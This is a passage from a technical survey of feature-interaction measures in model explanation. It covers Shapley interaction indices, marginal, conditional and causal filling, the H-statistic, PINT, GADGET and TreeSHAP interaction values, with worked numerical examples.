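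The same calculation works for any model. If each of two features determines the other, then v(first), v(second) and v(both) all equal the prediction, and the conditional interaction is the average output minus the prediction. Two models with the same average and the same prediction receive the same score, however they combine the features. (For features that are only ever 1 or −1, the product of identical features is always 1, so the score in the table is 0 at ρ = 1.)

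Conditional scores also depend on which columns count as features. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of a feature changes the Shapley values of all the others, even if the model's predictions stay the same. Interactions change as well. For the product x₁x₂ with independent features, the Shapley interaction index of x₁ and x₂ is 1. Adding a column x₃ that always equals x₂, but that the model doesn't use, lowers the index to 1/2, because x₂ adds nothing once x₃ is known. The pair x₁ and x₃ also gets 1/2. Marginal filling leaves the original score at 1. Kumar and colleagues raise this problem for fairness audits, where two audits of the same model can produce different figures if only one includes a copy of a sensitive feature such as race.

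### Questions about inputs that never occur

The main objection to marginal filling is that it can query the model on impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model trained on three features, the third of which is engineered as x₃ = x₁x₂. To value x₁ and x₂ without x₃, marginal filling has to replace x₃ with another number, and almost any other number breaks the equation. No such row appeared in the training data, so the model's output there depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

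The two-feature example shows how much damage this can do. Let ρ = 1, so that only (1, 1) and (−1, −1) ever occur, and consider models that return 1 on both of these rows and some number c on the two mixed rows. Whole-row filling gives an interaction of

1 − (1 + c)/2 − (1 + c)/2 + 1 = 1 − c.

This is 2 for the product (c = −1), 0 for a constant model (c = 1) and 100 if c is −99. These models all make the same predictions on every row that can occur. A dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones KernelSHAP creates, so that the explanations look fair.

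Conditional filling returns 0 for every value of c. On the rows that occur, the product equals the constant 1, and no procedure that uses only those rows can distinguish the product from the constant. A measure that returns 0 for every additive model and still detects the product has to query the mixed rows. The choice of filling method therefore depends partly on whether "the model multiplies these features" is meaningful when the features never vary separately in the data. It is meaningful to someone who will run the model on new data where the correlation is weaker, and less so to someone who is certain that the correlation will hold.

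The interaction measure in *PredDiff* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2021) draws the two absent features from their distribution given all the *other* features, but never conditions one member of the pair on the other. The measure is therefore always 0 for a model with no term that contains both features. With only two features, there is nothing else to condition on, so the measure gives the same result as whole-row filling, which is 1 + ρ for the product. It avoids impossible combinations of the pair with the remaining features, but not within the pair. Blücher and colleagues equate their measure with the discrete derivative that the Shapley interaction index averages, taken in the context of all other features. With conditional filling, the two are guaranteed to be equal only if the paired features are independent given the rest. For x₁ + x₂, the measure is 0 and the derivative is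 −2ρ.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum defended marginal filling in 2020 with a causal argument. They distinguish a quantity in the world, such as a person's income, from the number entered in a program's income field. A change in the person's income may change other things, but changing the number in the field leaves the other fields as they are. An explanation of the program concerns the fields, so the right value for a set S is the average output when the fields in S are fixed and the others vary as they do in the data, which is whole-row filling. On this view, giving credit to x₂ in the model f = x₁ is a mistake.

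Sundararajan and Najmi made the same complaint that year in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, in terms of the axioms. Under conditional filling, a feature that never changes the model's output can still change v, so the dummy axiom does not guarantee it a score of 0. They also object that the scores depend on how sparse the data are. If no two rows share a value in any column, matching on any one feature picks out a single row, so every feature seems to determine the prediction and all of them receive equal Shapley values. They prefer a single baseline and prove a uniqueness theorem for the resulting scores. The theorem takes the baseline as given, so it can't be used to choose between the 4, the 1 and the 0 in the table.

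Conditional filling can be justified when the question is about information. Kumar and colleagues point to Adler and colleagues, who wanted to detect proxies such as the neighbourhoods that lenders once used in place of race. Someone looking for a proxy wants to know whether a feature predicts the output, even if the model doesn't read it. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two fillings a catch-22, which seems fair for single features. For interactions, the case for conditional filling is weaker, because most people who ask about them want to know whether the model combines two features, and a method that gives −2ρ for a plain sum cannot show that.

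Conditional filling also requires estimating a separate distribution for each set of known features, and errors in these estimates affect the interaction. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8, but the model that fills in absent values has learned only 0.4. Each feature alone then has a value of 0.4 instead of 0.8, and the interaction in the product is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.8 = 1, five times the correct conditional value of 0.2.

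### When one feature causes the other

A causal value function replaces "given that x₁ is 1" with "after someone sets x₁ to 1". *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) defines v(S) as the expected outcome after setting the features in S to their values in the input. The effects spread to other features along the arrows of a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. If the outcome is the output of the two-feature model, the result depends on why x₁ and x₂ are correlated.

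| Source of the correlation | Interaction in x₁x₂ | Interaction in x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A common cause | 1 + ρ | 0 |
| x₁ causes x₂ | 1 | −ρ |
| x₂ causes x₁ | 1 | −ρ |

If x₁ and x₂ share a common cause and neither affects the other, setting one leaves the other unchanged, so the values are the same as with whole-row filling. If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₁ to 1 moves the average of x₂ to ρ, but setting x₂ does nothing to x₁. The average product is then ρ with neither feature set, ρ with only x₁ set, 0 with only x₂ set and 1 with both set, which gives an interaction of 1. All three rows of the table describe the same data and the same model, so no amount of data on x₁ and x₂ alone can show which row applies.

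Witter and colleagues reduce the computation this approach requires but still need the graph. They group sets of features whose interventions have the same effect. For example, if every path from x₁ to the outcome passes through x₃, setting x₁ makes no difference once x₃ is set. Their algorithm computes exact Shapley values in time proportional to the number of groups, which ranges from n to 2ⁿ for n features, and they adapt it to the Shapley interaction index. They also prove that checking the interventions on single features is enough to determine whether all the required values can be estimated from observational data.

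### Breakfast, diabetes and cc-Shapley

Other users want an explanation to tell them about the world, such as which factors go with a disease. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how conditioning can mislead them even with a perfect predictor. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose G to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. In their simplified example,

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U,

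where C is the carbohydrate intake, Y is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the others, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. C averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25 and is independent of Y.

The value of a set of features is the probability of diabetes given those features. Given only a glucose reading of 133, the probability is about 28%. If the patient also ate 90 units of carbohydrate, it drops below 1%, because breakfast accounts for most of the excess glucose. If the patient ate only 30, it rises to 99%. Knowing only the carbohydrate intake leaves the probability at 15%, the same as with no features known, so the Shapley value of carbohydrates is half of the pair interaction. For a glucose reading of 133 and 90 units of carbohydrate, the interaction is about −0.28 and carbohydrates receive −0.14, as if a large breakfast protected against diabetes.

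Glucose is a collider, a variable with two causes. Fixing a collider makes its causes correlated even if they were independent before, and Martin and Haufe call the resulting false association collider bias. The carbohydrates act as a suppressor, a feature that helps the prediction only by removing noise from another feature. Marginal filling wouldn't solve the problem, because the best predictor subtracts 0.4C from the glucose reading, so its output falls when C rises and G stays the same. The negative score correctly describes the predictor, but it doesn't describe how breakfast relates to disease.

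cc-Shapley, short for causal context Shapley, treats a feature differently from its context. It observes the feature being scored but *sets* the other features in the context by intervention. Setting a patient's glucose by hand reveals nothing about the cause of a high reading, so carbohydrates score 0. Setting the carbohydrates still removes their influence from the reading, so glucose keeps the full benefit. Intervening on every feature, as in the causal value function above, would go too far here. Neither glucose nor breakfast causes diabetes in this example, so both would score 0.

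The method has no direct counterpart for pairs. Adding carbohydrates to the context changes the contribution of glucose, but adding glucose does not change the contribution of carbohydrates. An ordinary discrete derivative can serve as the score of a pair because it has the same value whichever feature is added to the context.

Martin and Haufe tested the idea on 3,000 random linear causal models with eight features each. They compared the weight of one feature alone with its weight when a second feature was in the context. Where the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the first feature's weight a lot, but intervening on it left the weight unchanged. In a larger synthetic diabetes example, ordinary Shapley values made a high body-mass index look protective, but cc-Shapley values did not. On real measurements of eight proteins, ordinary Shapley values gave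 high levels of the protein PKC a mixed or negative relevance for the protein PKA, but cc-Shapley kept the slight positive relevance that PKC has by itself.

The simulations support the claim about colliders, which Martin and Haufe also prove. The protein result is weaker evidence, because nobody knows how relevant PKC should be, and agreement with its stand-alone association is not an independent check. The method also needs a correct causal graph without hidden common causes, and two fitted models for each combination of feature and context.

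### How much the choice matters in trained models

The August 2026 study *How do features act in an individual prediction?* compared two ways of sampling the background for random forests on six public datasets, with 20 predictions from each dataset. One sampler drew from all training rows. The other drew from the 20, 50 or 200 rows nearest to the explained input on the two features most correlated with the one being scored. For each sampler, the study ranked the features by how much the prediction changed when each was replaced. It then used Kendall's τ to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

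| Dataset | Kendall's τ, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.47–0.58 |
| Wine quality | 0.53–0.60 |
| Adult income | 0.55–0.65 |
| Bike sharing | 0.61–0.70 |
| Diabetes indicators | 0.68–0.76 |
| Medical insurance | 0.80–0.82 |

The largest changes affected strongly correlated features, such as latitude and longitude. In every dataset except insurance, agreement rose steadily with the number of neighbours. This is expected because the two samplers become the same with enough neighbours. The figures therefore depend on the neighbourhood size as well as on the data.

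The share of the explained effects that came from interactions moved by at most 0.07, but the study's design can't show whether interactions are robust to the choice between marginal and conditional filling. Its conditional sampler, which uses nearest neighbours, picks a set of rows once and uses the same rows in all four terms of each difference, so any additive effect cancels, as it does with a fixed baseline. Conditional filling in the sense of this section draws from a different distribution for each set of known features, which produces the −2ρ. In the study's own benchmark test with two correlated features that did not interact, its sampler gave every non-interacting pair a score of 0 when applied to the true function, whereas conditional filling would have given the correlated pair a non-zero score.

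In the same test, the neighbour sampler was worse than marginal sampling at finding the pair that did interact. It ranked that pair first in 79% of explanations for a random forest and 84% for gradient-boosted trees. The study keeps marginal sampling as the default and recommends reporting results from both when features are strongly correlated.

Even when the method for filling in missing features is fixed, the choice of background rows adds noise. The study explained ten predictions of a random forest ten times each, drawing a new background sample every time. With 100 background rows, the scores of the truly interacting pairs varied by 31% of their mean under k-SII, an efficient index built from the Shapley interaction index.

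### What to report with an interaction score

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, published in July 2026, proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature scores. The checklist was written for single features and is not an agreed standard, but four of its items apply directly to the disagreements above. Under these items, a study should state the baseline or reference distribution and the number of samples drawn from it; the value function; the approximation error, with random seeds and variance if sampling is used; and the known failure modes likely in its setting.

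Calling the value function "marginal" is not specific enough for interactions, because filling absent features with whole rows and drawing each feature separately give results that differ by ρ for the product. A usable statement for that example would be: "The interaction between x₁ and x₂ at (1, 1) is 1.8, measured on the model's raw output. We filled absent features with whole rows from a random sample of 1,000 training rows, which gives a standard error of 0.06. The features have a correlation of 0.8." With 100 rows, the standard error would be 0.2. Printing the four values of v takes little space for a single pair and shows which of them rely on artificial inputs.

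The checklist's worked example, a credit-risk model with 14 features, shows how easily the last item can go wrong. The example uses marginal filling with 1,000 reference rows from the training data. It includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 and that marginal Shapley values understate their joint effect. If "joint effect" means the interaction, correlation alone does not justify this claim. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), whole-row filling gives the correlated pair a larger interaction than conditional filling does (1 + ρ versus 1 − ρ). A study with correlated features could compute the interaction both ways and report both values.

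## The H-statistic: one interaction score for a whole dataset

The H-statistic squares interactions before adding them up over a dataset, so that positive and negative ones don't cancel. *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) defines it using partial dependence, the model's average output when we fix chosen features and let the others vary over the data.

The partial dependence on x₁ at the value 3 is the model's average output over all the rows when x₁ is set to 3 in each row and the other columns are left unchanged. Repeating this for other values gives a curve, and varying two features at once gives a surface. Each point is a v(S) under whole-row marginal filling, so H also relies on artificial inputs when features are correlated.

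### Computing H step by step

For features j and k, let F_j and F_k be the two curves and F_jk the surface, each shifted so that it averages 0 over the data. If the features don't interact, the surface is the sum of the curves. H measures how far it departs from that sum:

H² = Σ [F_jk − F_j − F_k]² / Σ F_jk²

Both sums run over the rows of the data, using each row's own values. Suppose the model is f = x₁x₂ and the data consist of the four combinations of 1 and 3. The average output is 4. The partial dependence on x₁ is 2 at x₁ = 1 and 6 at x₁ = 3, so subtracting the average gives shifted values of −2 and 2. The shifted values for x₂ are the same.

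| Row (x₁, x₂) | Output | Shifted surface | Shifted curves, x₁ and x₂ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | −3 | −2, −2 | 1 |
| (1, 3) | 3 | −1 | −2, 2 | −1 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | −1 | 2, −2 | −1 |
| (3, 3) | 9 | 5 | 2, 2 | 1 |

The squared gaps add up to 4 and the squared surface values to 36, so H² is 1/9 and H is 1/3. Each gap is the pair's Möbius coefficient for that row under whole-row filling, minus the coefficient's average over the data. The numerator therefore measures how much the interaction varies from row to row.

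Friedman and Popescu define two related statistics. One measures how strongly a single feature interacts with all the others, and the other measures three-way interaction that the pairs don't explain. They suggest starting with the single-feature statistic, then finding which features each one interacts with, and testing triples if a feature interacts with more than one other.

With N rows, each point on a curve or surface takes N predictions, so one pair of features takes about 3N² predictions, or 3 million for 1,000 rows. Using a sample of the rows saves time but makes H noisier, as *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) notes.

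### Why H does not measure the size of an interaction

If x₁ and x₂ are independent, with mean μ and variance 1, the gap for f = x₁x₂ is (x₁ − μ)(x₂ − μ), which has variance 1. The product itself has variance (1 + μ²)² − μ⁴ = 1 + 2μ². Therefore

H² = 1 / (1 + 2μ²).

H is 1 at μ = 0, 1/3 at μ = 2 and 0.07 at μ = 10, although the function is the same each time. If z₁ and z₂ are the deviations from the mean, the product is z₁z₂ + μz₁ + μz₂ + μ². The separate effects grow with μ while the interaction stays the same, so only the denominator of H changes. H correctly measures the interaction's share of the pair's joint effect, but two hospitals that run the same model on patients of different average ages can get different values.

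Multiplying f by 0.001 doesn't change H, because it shrinks the numerator and the denominator equally. For the model 10x₃ + 0.001x₁x₂, with independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, H for x₁ and x₂ is 1, even though their interaction accounts for one hundred-millionth of the variance in the predictions.

Friedman and Popescu warn that H doesn't necessarily reflect an interaction's importance to the model. For readers who care only about influential interactions, they suggest dividing by the variance of the whole prediction, which would reduce the value in this example from 1 to 0.0001. They also note that only features that matter to the model overall need to be checked.

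*A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) shows what can happen without that filter. It describes gradient-boosted trees fitted to simulated data in which x₁ and x₂ interact. The pairs (x₈, x₉) and (x₇, x₁₀) had the highest H values, although none of these four features appears in the true model. The paper describes this as surprising, but small denominators would explain it, because a good model's predictions hardly change with irrelevant features and H is then one tiny number divided by another.

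*Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) describes the same problem in terms of limits. An additive surface scores 0 and a pure interaction scores 1, however small they are, so no value of H for a completely flat surface would make the score continuous. A false interaction can keep its high score even as it fades with improvements to the model. The paper instead ranks pairs by the squared size of the surface's non-additive part, without dividing it by anything. It proves that this ranks every interacting pair above every other pair if the error in each estimated surface is less than half the size of the weakest true interaction. If that interaction has size 1, every interacting pair has an estimated size above 0.5, and every other pair has one below 0.5.

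*Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* also offers a version of H on the scale of the model's output. For the product, the square root of the average squared gap is 1 at every μ, and 0.001 after the rescaling. These values are hard to compare between models with different outputs, so the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) counts the lack of units as one of H's advantages.

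The survey also notes that nobody has established what counts as a strong value of H, and that H can exceed 1. H is at most 1 when the features are independent, but correlated features have no such limit. Suppose a dataset has three rows at (0, 0) and one at (1, 1). The model returns 0 at (0, 0), 1 at (1, 1), and c at (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur in the data. H is then |c − 1/2|, which is 0 at c = 1/2, where the model is additive, and 1.5 at c = 2.

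*A Next-Generation Snow Albedo Parameterization for Climate Modeling using Constrained Machine Learning* (2026) reports H for all six pairs of inputs to a small neural network. The values range from 0.04 to 0.18, and the paper concludes that interactions account for less than 5% of the prediction's variance. This misreads the denominator, which is the variance of one pair's joint partial dependence, not of the prediction. If the inputs are independent, the 5% limit still holds for any single pair, because the joint partial dependence can't vary more than the prediction. But the six squared values add up to 0.086, so all the pairs together could account for up to 8.6% of the prediction's variance, and interactions among three or four inputs would add to that.

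### Spurious interactions from correlated features

H describes the fitted model, but Friedman and Popescu wanted to learn about the process behind the data. They call an interaction spurious if the model contains it but the true relationship doesn't. Even a highly accurate model can have large spurious interactions if its features are strongly correlated (collinear).

Suppose the true outcome is x₁², and x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.99. A model that computes x₁x₂ then has a mean squared error of only about 1% of the outcome's variance. H for the pair is 0 for the true function but 1 for the model, because each feature averages 0 and so both of the model's partial dependence curves are flat.

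To discourage such interactions, Friedman and Popescu changed the way their model grows its decision trees. The model, RuleFit, adds up weighted rules from many trees, and a rule such as "x₁ above 3 and x₂ below 5" can introduce an interaction. An ordinary tree splits each group of rows on the feature that gives the largest improvement. The modified tree first multiplies the improvement by a factor κ, greater than 1, for any feature already used higher up the same branch. With κ = 1.2, if x₁ has already been used and offers an improvement of 10, its score becomes 12, and the tree chooses it over its near copy x₂, which has 11. Too large a κ would keep out real interactions, so they recommend the largest value that doesn't reduce accuracy on held-out data. This method only works for models made of trees.

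Noise can also produce a positive H, so they simulate the values to expect when no interaction exists:

1. Fit a model that has no interactions.
2. Shuffle its errors among the rows and add them to its predictions. The new outcomes contain no interactions, but the features keep their correlations.
3. Fit the full model to the new outcomes in the same way as to the original data, and compute H.
4. Repeat with new shuffles, then compare the original H with the mean and spread of the simulated values.

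They tried this on 5,000 simulated rows with 100 features, only eight of which affected the outcome. With ten artificial datasets for comparison, they used H to correctly identify a three-way interaction among x₁, x₂ and x₃ and a pair interaction between x₄ and x₅, and found no evidence of others among the features they plotted. But they drew all the features independently, so this test doesn't show how well the method handles collinearity. In data on house prices in 506 Boston neighbourhoods, where the true interactions are unknown, they found that the number of rooms interacts with pollution and with the pupil–teacher ratio.

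The simulation works for any type of model, but it requires retraining, so someone who can only query the model can't use it. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* lists the need for refitting as a weakness of H because refitting isn't always feasible for complex models.

### PINT and a test with a near copy

*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) proposes a procedure called PINT for detecting interactions. It can use individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how the prediction for one row changes as one feature varies. Their average over all rows is the partial dependence curve. If the feature doesn't interact with any other feature, the ICE curves all coincide once each is shifted to average 0, so PINT adds up the squared distances between the shifted curves and their average.

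PINT then shuffles the outcomes among the rows, refits the model and recalculates this total, typically 100 or 200 times. It selects a feature if the original total exceeds about 95% of the totals from the shuffled data. Shuffling the outcomes removes the separate effects along with the interactions, whereas Friedman and Popescu's simulation keeps the separate effects. This is one reason Herbinger and colleagues call PINT a procedure and not a formal statistical test.

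They compared PINT with H on the function

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2x₁x₂,

where x₃ is x₂ plus noise and the two have a correlation of about 0.9. A fourth feature, x₄, has no effect. Only x₁ and x₂ interact, but a model could partly use x₃ in place of x₂. For each of two sample sizes, 300 and 500 rows, they fitted a support vector machine, a flexible type of model, to 30 simulated datasets.

The study tested single features rather than pairs, so a false interaction between x₁ and x₃ could only show up as a selection of x₃. PINT never selected x₃ or x₄. It selected x₁ and x₂ except for a few misses when it used accumulated local effects, an alternative to partial dependence that stays closer to the data. Sample size had no clear influence.

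H was above 0 at both sample sizes even for x₄, and its values for x₃ were high enough that some thresholds would include it. Herbinger and colleagues didn't set a threshold, so H has no selection rate to compare with PINT's. They also didn't calibrate H with Friedman and Popescu's simulation, which would have made the comparison fairer.

A positive H for x₃ could even correctly describe the fitted model. A model that computed −x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ instead of −2x₁x₂ would have a mean squared error of 0.03. The support vector machines had errors of 0.028 and 0.027, so they could have been this accurate even with a large part of the interaction moved to x₃.

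PINT did worse in harder tests. When the separate effects were curved and the correlation was about 0.9, it selected non-interacting features more often than the intended 5%, especially with partial dependence and strong interactions. It also selected x₃ too often when the true interaction was x₁ times the exponential of x₂, and x₃ was almost equal to that exponential. The model probably learned the product x₁x₃ instead, because it is simpler to learn.

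### Opposite effects in different regions

Interactions can still cancel despite the squaring, because partial dependence averages over the other features before H squares the result. Take f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. The model adds x₁x₂ when x₃ is 1 and subtracts it when x₃ is −1. Over the whole dataset, the joint partial dependence on x₁ and x₂ is x₁ + x₂, so H for that pair is 0. H is 0.58 when computed on only the half of the data where x₃ is 1, and also 0.58 on the half where x₃ is −1.

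The other two pairs also have an H of 0. The single-feature statistic for x₁ is 0.58, so someone following Friedman and Popescu's sequence would learn that x₁ interacts with something, find no partner for it and never reach the three-way test. *Beyond Interaction Scores* defines such pairs as non-interacting because their averaged surfaces are additive.

In other cases H detects the interaction but doesn't show where the effect changes. Herbinger and colleagues use a function that equals 3x₁ + x₃ when x₃ is above 0 and −3x₁ + x₃ otherwise, with independent features spread evenly between −1 and 1. The partial dependence curve of x₁ is flat, as if x₁ had no effect. H for x₁ and x₃ is 0.95, which indicates a strong interaction but doesn't show that the effect of x₁ reverses when x₃ crosses 0. *VINE* (2019) makes the same objection to interaction scores in general, and groups ICE curves with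 similar slopes instead.

GADGET, a method by Herbinger and colleagues, finds regions in which the ICE curves agree. It tries every available split of the data, measures how much the curves vary around their average on each side, and keeps the split with the lowest total. It then repeats the search within each part. In the example, the slopes for x₁ are 3 and −3, with a variance of 9. Splitting at x₃ = 0.5 leaves an average variance of 6, because the larger part still contains both slopes, while splitting at x₃ = 0 leaves no variance. For a neural network fitted to 500 rows from a noisy version of this function, GADGET split at x₃ = −0.003 and removed 98.6% of the variation in the curves for x₁.

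An earlier method, *REPID* (2022), finds such regions for one feature at a time, so each feature can have different regions. GADGET can search for regions that suit several features together. *GRANITE* (2026) places both in a broader framework for finding regions where different explanation methods agree.

A search that chooses one split at a time can still miss an interaction. In x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the slope for x₁ is 0 or 2, and splitting on x₂ or x₃ alone leaves both values equally common. If x₁ is the only feature of interest, no first split looks better than any other. Correlated features can also lead to a wrong split. When Herbinger and colleagues raised the correlation between x₁ and x₃ to 0.9 and used a neural network, GADGET with partial dependence chose the wrong feature for its first split in 30% of runs, while GADGET with accumulated local effects always chose the right one.

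Regions can also show differences between groups that a global curve hides. Herbinger and colleagues trained a model on data about 3,373 defendants to reproduce risk categories from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. On average, the predicted risk was only slightly higher for African-American than for Caucasian defendants. GADGET split the data at an age of about 32 and then by the number of prior crimes. The difference was larger among older defendants with many prior crimes and among younger defendants with few.

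In a model of hourly bike rentals, PINT selected only the hour and whether the day was a working day. One split on working days removed 88% of the variation in the curves for these two features, separating the rush-hour peaks of working days from the opposite pattern on days off. When the researchers added temperature by hand, GADGET used it to split the working days again, which reduced the variation for the hour by a further 15%. PINT had rejected temperature because the curves for temperature varied little more than expected by chance.

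## SHAP interaction values in tree models

SHAP interaction values come from the Shapley interaction index (SII). They give each pair of features a number for a single prediction, whereas the H-statistic gives each pair one number for a whole dataset. SHAP interaction values can be computed exactly if the model consists of decision trees.

### The index in full

The SII is a weighted average of discrete derivatives. For a set S of s features out of n,

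SII(S) = Σ [t! (n − t − s)! / (n − s + 1)!] · Δ(S, T),

where the sum runs over every context T that contains no member of S, t is the size of T, and Δ(S, T) is the discrete derivative of S in that context. For a single feature, this is the formula for the Shapley value. The weights correspond to choosing the size of the context first, with every size from 0 to n − s equally likely, and then choosing a context of that size at random.

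The same index is shorter in terms of Möbius coefficients:

SII(S) = Σ m(T) / (t − s + 1),

where the sum now runs over every set T that contains S, and t is the size of T. The coefficient m(T) affects the derivative of S only if the context includes all the other t − s members of T. When S is shuffled as a single block, this means that the block has to come after all of them, which has a probability of 1/(t − s + 1). A pair therefore gets its own coefficient in full, half of every three-way coefficient that involves it, a third of every four-way coefficient, and so on.

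For a set of any size, the recursive axiom takes out one member and scores the remaining features twice, once with that member always present and once with it always absent. The set's score is the first result minus the second. If the three-feature flat always has a balcony, the view adds 80 on a lower floor and 70 on the top floor, so its Shapley value is 75. If the flat never has a balcony, the view adds 30 or 50, depending on the floor, and its Shapley value is 40. The difference, 35, is the SII of the view and the balcony. Comparing the balcony's Shapley values with and without the view gives the same result.

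Applying the recursive axiom repeatedly reduces the score of any set to the scores of single features, so the axiom determines the index once those are fixed. The SII and the Banzhaf interaction index both satisfy linearity, symmetry, dummy and the recursive axiom. Singling out the SII also requires efficiency for the single-feature scores, which makes them Shapley values. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues omit this condition in *Beyond TreeSHAP*, where they describe the SII as the only index that satisfies the other four axioms.

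### From the index to a matrix

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, arranged the pairwise Shapley interaction index (SII) as a matrix. One of their example trees outputs a disease risk of 80 for a person with both a fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average output is 20. Knowing that a person has one symptom, but not whether they have the other, raises the average to 40. Knowing that they have both raises it to 80.

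The model outputs 20 with neither symptom, 40 with either one alone, and 80 with both. Each symptom therefore adds 20 if it enters first and 40 if it enters second, so both Shapley values are 30. The Shapley interaction index (SII) is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20. Each of the pair's two off-diagonal cells in the matrix holds half of this, 10, and each diagonal cell holds the remaining 20 of that symptom's Shapley value.

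| | Fever | Cough | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Cough | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The four cells add up to 60, the rise from 20 to 80. In larger models, too, each row adds up to a Shapley value and the whole matrix to the prediction minus the starting value. The diagonal thus restores the efficiency that the SII lacks. A reader who looks up one off-diagonal cell has to double it to get the interaction. (With the two halves joined, the scores are the n-Shapley values of order two.)

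Lundberg and colleagues also showed this tree to 34 people and asked them to divide the 60 points between the symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which supports the Shapley values. The study did not test the matrix, because participants could not assign points to the combination.

### What the mortality model showed

The main demonstration of the matrix uses NHANES I, a US health survey from the early 1970s, and a follow-up study that recorded which participants died. The 2018 version has 9,932 people and 14 features. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, used a larger version with 14,407 people, 79 features and 4,785 recorded deaths before 1992. Both models are gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. The first has 7,000 trees of depth at most 3, and the second has 6,765 of depth at most 4.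 Both predict the logarithm of a person's hazard, the rate of dying at a given time.

In the larger model, a systolic blood pressure of 180 mmHg adds 0.2 to 0.6 to the log-hazard, depending on the person's other features, which multiplies the hazard by 1.2 to 1.8. Age accounts for most of the spread, and high blood pressure adds more for younger people. In the smaller model, the diagonal values for blood pressure form a narrow curve, and adding each person's interaction value for blood pressure and age to them nearly reproduces the original Shapley values.

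Lundberg and colleagues suggest that high blood pressure is less surprising in older people and may take time to become fatal. Selection could also contribute, since older participants with high blood pressure had survived long enough to join the survey.

The interaction between age and sex was harder to see in the Shapley values. Being male adds about 0.6 to the log-hazard, roughly as much as seven extra years of age, and men have the higher risk at every age. The pair scores show that the gap is widest at about 60. Lundberg and colleagues consider cardiovascular deaths among men a plausible explanation. In a model of chronic kidney disease, they found that a high white blood cell count strengthens the effect of high blood urea nitrogen, which they take as support for the idea that inflammation plays a role.

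These interactions are on the log-hazard scale, so they concern relative risk. Suppose that the yearly risk of death is 0.2% for a younger person and 4% for an older one, and that high blood pressure multiplies the first by 1.8 and the second by 1.2. High blood pressure then adds 0.16 percentage points to the younger person's risk and 0.8 to the older person's, so the interaction has the opposite sign when measured in deaths.

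### Why trees allow exact computation

For an arbitrary model, computing an exact Shapley value requires the game's value for all 2ⁿ subsets of the n features. A tree is simpler because each leaf depends only on the features along the path to it, so every other feature is a dummy for that leaf. An ensemble's prediction is a sum over its trees, so by linearity its scores are the same sum of the trees' scores.

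The standard algorithm also uses the tree to fill in absent features, a method called path-dependent filling. It follows the input's branch at a split on a known feature, but if the feature is absent, it follows both branches and weights their results by the share of training rows that went each way. In the fever tree, with only the cough known, the branch without fever returns 0 and the branch with fever leads to the leaf with 80. Each branch gets half the weight, so the result is 40.

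Lundberg and colleagues' Tree SHAP algorithm does this for all feature sets at once. At each leaf, it records what proportion of the sets of each size arrive there, since the Shapley weights depend only on size. Its running time grows with the number of leaves times the square of the depth, instead of doubling with every added feature. To compute interactions, it applies the recursive axiom directly by running once with feature j present and once with it absent, then subtracting. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling would have needed more than three years of processor time to produce low-noise interaction values for their kidney data.

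Path-dependent filling is meant to estimate the conditional expectation, but it can differ from conditional filling when features are correlated. Suppose 40% of people have both fever and cough, 40% have neither, 10% have only fever, and 10% have only cough. The next table compares two trees that return 80 for people with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. One splits on fever first and the other on cough first.

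| Filling | v(none) | v(fever) | v(cough) | v(both) | Shapley values (fever, cough) | SII |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, fever first | 32 | 64 | 40 | 80 | 36, 12 | 8 |
| Path-dependent, cough first | 32 | 40 | 64 | 80 | 12, 36 | 8 |
| Conditional | 32 | 64 | 64 | 80 | 24, 24 | −16 |
| Marginal, whole rows | 32 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 24, 24 | 32 |

The two trees give every person the same prediction, but the symptom at the root gets three times as much credit as the other symptom. Lundberg and colleagues criticise an older method for crediting features according to their depth in the tree, and state that their own method is impartial. It is impartial for their AND functions, whose features are independent, but not for the function these two trees compute. The SII is the same for both trees only because the two symptoms are equally common. Their software also offers marginal filling,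 which takes longer because the program has to process each background row separately, and Lundberg and colleagues used 200 of these rows.

### Interactions of any order

Muschalik and colleagues extend the method to larger sets of features in an algorithm called TreeSHAP-IQ. It stores each leaf as a polynomial, which works as follows for the fever tree with equally common combinations. Only the leaf with 80 matters, because the others return 0. With no features known, a quarter of the weight reaches this leaf, so it contributes 20. Learning that the person has a fever doubles the contribution, and so does learning about the cough. The polynomial is

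20 · (2 + y) · (2 + y) = 80 + 80y + 20y².

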